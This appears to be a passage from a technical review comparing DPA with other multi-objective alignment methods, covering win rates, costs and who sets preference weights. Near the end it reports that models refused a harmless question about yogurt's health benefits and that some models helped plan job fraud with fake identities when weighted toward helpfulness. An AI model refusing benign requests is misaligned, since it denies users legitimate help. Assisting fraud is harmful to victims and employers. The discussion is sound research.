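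Mao and colleagues ran the same comparison on Zephyr-β and on an instruction-tuned Mistral model, neither of which had trained on directions. On UltraFeedback's prompts, the neighbours won between 51% and 53% of the time at every angle for both models, with no steady rise, so variety alone does not explain DPA's result there. On HelpSteer2's prompts, however, the Mistral model's figure rose from 52.1% at 10° to 94.3% at 45°, while DPA's rose only from 54.9% to 68.8%. Since the Mistral model had no trained range of directions, a rise with the angle does not by itself show that DPA's steering fails farther from its trained range.

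The angles also complicate the explanation. At a target of 45°, neighbours within 30° lie between 15° and 75°, entirely outside the trained range, yet the advantage on UltraFeedback was largest at that target.

The size of the effect depends on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of GPT-4o-mini, the UltraFeedback figures were 53.4% at 10° and 57.6% at 45°, and the HelpSteer figure fell from 54.9% to 52.2%. Human raters on HelpSteer2 showed almost no preference at 20° (50.6% for the neighbours) but a strong one at 45° (72.1%). However, the raters' instructions described verbosity as how appropriate the length was, so a positive weight on it meant a suitable length, whereas in DPA's prompt it means more words.

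The scoring may also contain a mistake. Mao and colleagues write that they used the reward model's sixth output as the verbosity score, but Wang's card for the reward model lists verbosity as the fifth output and says the sixth predicts UltraFeedback's overall score. The model's prompt template lists six qualities with verbosity last, which could explain the confusion. If the code matches their description, neither method selected answers for verbosity, even at 45°, where the user gives it as much weight as helpfulness.

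## How DPA compares with other ways to serve different users

Training a separate model for every set of priorities soon becomes too expensive as the number of objectives grows. If the weights on the objectives move in steps of 0.1 and add up to one, two objectives need 11 models, three need 66 and four need 286. DPA and the alternatives discussed here avoid this. They differ mainly in whether the user's preference enters through the prompt, the model's parameters, or the step at which the model picks each word.

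### Where the preference enters

The method most similar to DPA is Rewards-in-Context, from 2024. Like DPA, it fine-tunes a model on selected samples of the model's own answers, but its prompts contain target scores, as SteerLM's do. A formula converts the user's weights into those targets.

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MO-ODPO, which puts the weights in the prompt. The model writes two answers to each training prompt, reward models score them, and a DPO update favours the answer with the higher weighted sum. In the invented example, with brevity scored as 100 minus verbosity, weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on brevity give answer B 65.2 and answer C 64.4. Equal weights give B 63 and C 64, so the model is trained to prefer B under the first weights and C under the second. DPA also trains on different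 answers for different directions, but it discards the 15 losing answers, whereas MO-ODPO trains the model to avoid the losing answer.

MOC, which He, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Model for All*, also puts weights in the prompt. It trains the model with PPO and adds a penalty when the average scores differ too much from the weights. A weight of 0.3 therefore acts partly as a target score, so the result depends on how the developer scales the scores.

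Rewarded Soups, a 2023 method, leaves the prompt alone. Developers train one copy of a model for each objective, and then average the copies' parameters in the proportions the user wants:

$$\theta = 0.7\,\theta_{\text{helpful}} + 0.3\,\theta_{\text{brief}}$$

This relies on the average of two models behaving like a compromise between them. Zhong and colleagues object that the training never covers the intermediate preferences. Their own method, Panacea, does train on them. It adds a small correction to each of the model's matrices, and the user's weights set the strength of some parts of that correction:

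$$W = W_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j\, a_j b_j^{\top} + s \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, a_{k+i}\, b_{k+i}^{\top}$$

Here $W_0$ is the original matrix and $\lambda_i$ is the user's weight on objective $i$. Training sets the vectors $a$ and $b$, the scale $s$, and the strengths $\sigma_j$, which are the same for every user. Setting $\lambda_i$ to zero removes the part that belongs to objective $i$.

*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) trains one parameter update for helpfulness and another for verbosity, and lets the user scale each. The method, TS-DPO, trains a linear approximation of the model so that the two updates can be added predictably. When answers to 100 prompts were scored with DPA's reward model, those from TS-DPO were more helpful than those from a combination of ordinary DPO updates, at similar or lower verbosity,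 over almost the whole range. The model had only about one billion parameters, and the comparison did not include DPA.

Multi-objective decoding, from 2024, also needs one expert model per objective, but it combines their predictions for each word. Suppose the helpfulness expert gives odds of four to one for continuing an answer rather than stopping, and the brevity expert gives odds of one to four. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the combined odds of continuing are $4^{0.75} \times 4^{-0.25}$, or two to one. Every expert has to process every word, so two objectives take roughly twice the computation of one.

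A newer decoding method, CAGE, leaves the language model unchanged and uses a reward model for each objective to influence its choice of words. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object to adding up scores, so in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* they treat the objectives as parties in a game. Yet they prove that the outcome maximises the user's weighted sum of scores, less penalties for departing from the original model, so CAGE still combines the objectives linearly.

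| Method | Preference enters | Models stored | Cost per answer | User supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | Prompt | One | One model's normal cost | Direction with signed weights |
| Rewards-in-Context | Prompt | One | Normal | Weights, converted to target scores |
| MO-ODPO, MOC | Prompt | One | Normal | Non-negative weights |
| Rewarded Soups | Parameters | One per objective | Normal, plus merging for each new preference | Non-negative weights |
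| Panacea | Parameters | One, with a small part per objective | Normal, plus setting those parts | Non-negative weights |
| TS-DPO | Parameters | One, plus an update per objective | Normal, plus adding the updates | A multiplier for each update |
| Multi-objective decoding | Each word | One per objective | Every model runs for every word | Non-negative weights |
| CAGE | Each word | One, plus a reward model per objective | Normal, plus scoring and solving the game for every word | Non-negative weights |

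A service with many users has good reason to put the preference in the prompt, as DPA does. Gupta and colleagues point out that merging parameters for each query takes more computation as the number of objectives and possible weights grows. But adding an objective is easier with Rewarded Soups or multi-objective decoding, which need only one more expert. DPA would need a reward model that scores the new objective, and would then have to be fully retrained.

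### Whether DPA steers less well

Gupta and colleagues wrote that prompt-based methods had so far shown "less steerability and worse performance" than the alternatives. They cited Rewards-in-Context and DPA as methods that combine supervised fine-tuning with rejection sampling.

The MO-ODPO paper did not test DPA. It compared MO-ODPO with Rewarded Soups, a DPO-trained version of Rewarded Soups, a prompt-based reinforcement learning method and Rewards-in-Context. Even for Rewards-in-Context, the results only partly support the judgement. Rewards-in-Context produced a good spread of trade-offs early in training, but more training did not raise its scores. MO-ODPO started with higher scores and a narrow spread, and the spread widened with training.

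Gemini 1.0 Ultra also judged 1,000 responses on one objective at a time, and MO-ODPO's win rate was 3–15% higher than the baselines'. This test suits steerable models better than AlpacaEval does, because an answer written for a user who wants harmlessness gets credit for being harmless.

He and colleagues found clearer evidence against Rewards-in-Context when they checked whether raising a weight moved the scores in the right direction. They used Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when the order is perfect. MOC scored 1.00 on both tests, while Rewards-in-Context scored 0.91 for harmlessness against helpfulness and 0.78 for humour against helpfulness. With 11 settings, 0.78 means that about 6 of the 55 pairs were in the wrong order.

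DPA might do better than Rewards-in-Context, since a preference direction cannot specify an impossible combination of scores. But both methods fine-tune on answers selected with a particular reward model. When Lee and colleagues rescored several methods' answers with reward models not used in training, Rewards-in-Context fell well behind the methods based on reinforcement learning. DPA's lead over DPO similarly shrank when an outside judge evaluated the answers.

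MO-ODPO does not always steer well either. Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 with it, updating only a small set of added parameters, and the results stayed similar whatever weights they requested. If a model's two answers rarely trade one objective against the other, the same answer usually wins under every weighting, and the model learns little from the weights. They attribute the failure to their setting, since the original experiments used a larger model and longer training. DPA has the same weakness in principle, but its 16 answers are more likely than two to include a trade-off.

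### Training on the trade-offs a model serves worst

Any prompt-based method must choose which preferences to train the model on. DPA samples directions uniformly, which gives little weight to users who prefer answer C, the best answer for 14% of the directions. Suppose a change to the model lowers these users' score by one point and raises everyone else's by one. The average rises by 0.72 points, so the change improves DPA's objective. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that a region of preferences with less than half the probability can do worse while the average improves.

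Their method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution during training:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_\alpha\ \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[\,w \cdot J(\theta,w)\,\big]$$

$J(\theta,w)$ is the list of average scores when the prompt specifies weights $w$. $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$ is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random weights that add up to one. Its parameters $\alpha$ determine whether the draws cluster around balanced weights, spread evenly or favour a single objective.

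Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the model answers eight prompts, each with randomly drawn weights, and the algorithm adjusts $\alpha$ to make the weights with low scores more likely. It replaces raw scores with something close to each answer's rank in the batch, so that an objective with larger numbers does not dominate. In the second, the model answers 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution, and PPO updates the model. The prompts state the preference in words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and briefly describe each objective.

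Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO with the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. On prompts from BeaverTails, they compared each method's lowest weighted score across 11 settings of harmlessness and helpfulness. MAESTRO's lowest score was 0.76. The next best was 0.41, for Bone Soups, a variant of Rewarded Soups whose experts each train on a mixture of objectives. Panacea had 0.32, Rewarded Soups 0.29 and Rewards-in-Context 0.02. With humour in place of harmlessness, MAESTRO's lowest score was 1.08 and the next best was 0.67.

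The advantage disappeared on a summarisation task with two objectives, the quality of the summary and its faithfulness to the original. The reward models for these objectives hardly conflicted, and MAESTRO's lowest score ranked only fourth of the five.

These comparisons mix the effect of the moving distribution with other differences between the methods. An ablation isolates the distribution's effect by running MAESTRO with three fixed distributions instead. The one concentrated on balanced weights was the best of the three at trading off harmlessness against helpfulness, but the worst for humour against helpfulness. The full method matched or beat all three on both pairs, though its advantage on the first pair was modest. Gupta and colleagues had already found with MO-ODPO that the effect of a distribution depends on the task. Training mainly on extreme weights produced an assistant that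 was either helpful or harmless with little in between, but on summaries, training on balanced weights narrowed the range of results.

MAESTRO also trained quickly, taking 8.95 hours on an A100 graphics card, compared with 18.53 for Rewarded Soups, 20.12 for Rewards-in-Context, 20.37 for Panacea and 101.94 for training 11 separate models. The MAESTRO paper cites DPA but does not include it in its comparison table or experiments. DPA's developers reported 240 GPU hours, but that figure can't be compared fairly with these because they used different hardware and data and sampled many more answers per prompt.

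DPA also fixes its distribution in advance, so it could benefit from the same idea. However, MAESTRO's rule would need changing. With the four invented answers, a model that serves every user perfectly scores 78.0 at 0° but only 19.8 at −45°, because verbosity counts against the answer at −45°. An algorithm that selects the direction with the lowest score would therefore keep selecting −45°, however well the model did there. The rule would have to compare each score with the best one available for that direction.

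### Who sets the direction

DPA leaves the choice of direction to the user. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Preference Orchestrator* that people struggle to make such choices, for example when they want advice on a sensitive political topic and have to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. Their system instead predicts each objective's weight from the prompt. To train it, they take answers that people preferred, score them on every objective, and convert the scores into weights, with higher scores giving larger weights.

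On AlpacaEval 2, a model trained with the predicted weights won 47.3% of comparisons, compared with 41.4% for one trained with equal weights. The baselines did not include DPA. The way the system derives its weights is questionable, because a high score on an objective shows that an answer did well on it, not that anyone cared about it. For instance, nearly every answer to a question about baking is harmless, but that doesn't make harmlessness the baker's main concern.

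Liu and colleagues also criticise DPA for drawing its training directions at random, which they say wastes effort on combinations that don't suit the prompt. That would be true if each prompt had one right balance, but people who ask the same question can want answers of different lengths, so a model has to be trained on several directions to serve them all.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model whose developers include four of DPA's. ArmoRM scores answers on 19 objectives, and a small network automatically sets the weight of each one based on the prompt. Safety can then count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a mathematics problem. The network learns to set these weights from pairs of better and worse answers.

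ArmoRM also subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of its other scores, chosen so that the adjusted scores don't correlate with verbosity on UltraFeedback. A similar adjustment could help DPA, whose helpfulness score may partly reward length. On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built on.

Both systems infer weights from the prompt alone, without using any information about the user. The three users who asked about the moon landing would therefore all get the same weights, and User 2 would be no better off.

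*UC-MOA* by Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) can learn a user's preferences from ratings of a few example answers. It trains a library of utility functions, each of which combines an answer's scores into one number in a different way, and finds the function that best matches the user's ratings. Users can supply weights instead. The prompt then contains only the chosen function's index, because Cheng and colleagues doubt that language models interpret exact numbers reliably. The same doubt applies to the formula in DPA's prompt.

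The functions are non-linear, so they can express preferences that no DPA direction can, such as wanting brevity only up to a point. One of them might choose answer D. But a user can't know what function number 5 stands for. Every function also rises with every score, so the developer has to decide in advance whether to reward verbosity or brevity.

A system could also infer a user's DPA direction from their choices. In the invented example, a user who prefers B to both A and C must have an angle between −38.7° and −18.4°, so two consistent choices narrow the 45° range to about 20°. Real choices are noisier, and the personal weights that Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated from past ratings did not detectably improve predictions.

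### What users should control

DPA is a form of steerable pluralism, but its users can only choose among objectives that developers selected and annotators scored. A user who cares most about plain language, for example, has no weight to adjust for it. An objective's name can also be misleading. Lee and colleagues found that models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt, because the reward model used in training gave such refusals high scores.

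DPA doesn't estimate what a population thinks or help a group agree on shared rules. A school that wants one setting for all its pupils still has to pick a direction, and an average of their preferences might suit none of them. With two objectives, the pupils could choose the median of their preferred angles by majority vote, but with three or more, there may be no direction that would beat every alternative in a majority vote.

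There is still a strong case for letting users choose when the choice mainly affects them. A user who asks for too short an answer, for example, can ask again. He and colleagues argue that preferences fixed by developers cannot suit people who want empathy in one situation and efficiency in another. Zhong and colleagues add that training a single model on conflicting labels can worsen bias against underrepresented groups.

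Harmlessness is different because a harmful answer may hurt people other than the user. Gupta and colleagues asked several models how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller, with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness. The model trained with prompt-based reinforcement learning recommended a résumé with made-up qualifications. The Rewards-in-Context model suggested a false name and address, with a warning about getting caught, and the MO-ODPO model advised against the plan. When they reversed the weights, all three models declined to help.

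Two of the models therefore assisted with fraud at a positive weight on harmlessness. DPA's format also allows negative weights, under which a more harmful answer would score higher. Its developers reported no tests with a negative weight on harmlessness, so it is unclear whether their model would follow one. A company that offers such a model could reject negative weights on harmlessness or set a minimum weight, and a network like ArmoRM's could raise the minimum for riskier prompts. These limits would work only while the company controls the system prompt, because anyone who downloads the model can write their own.
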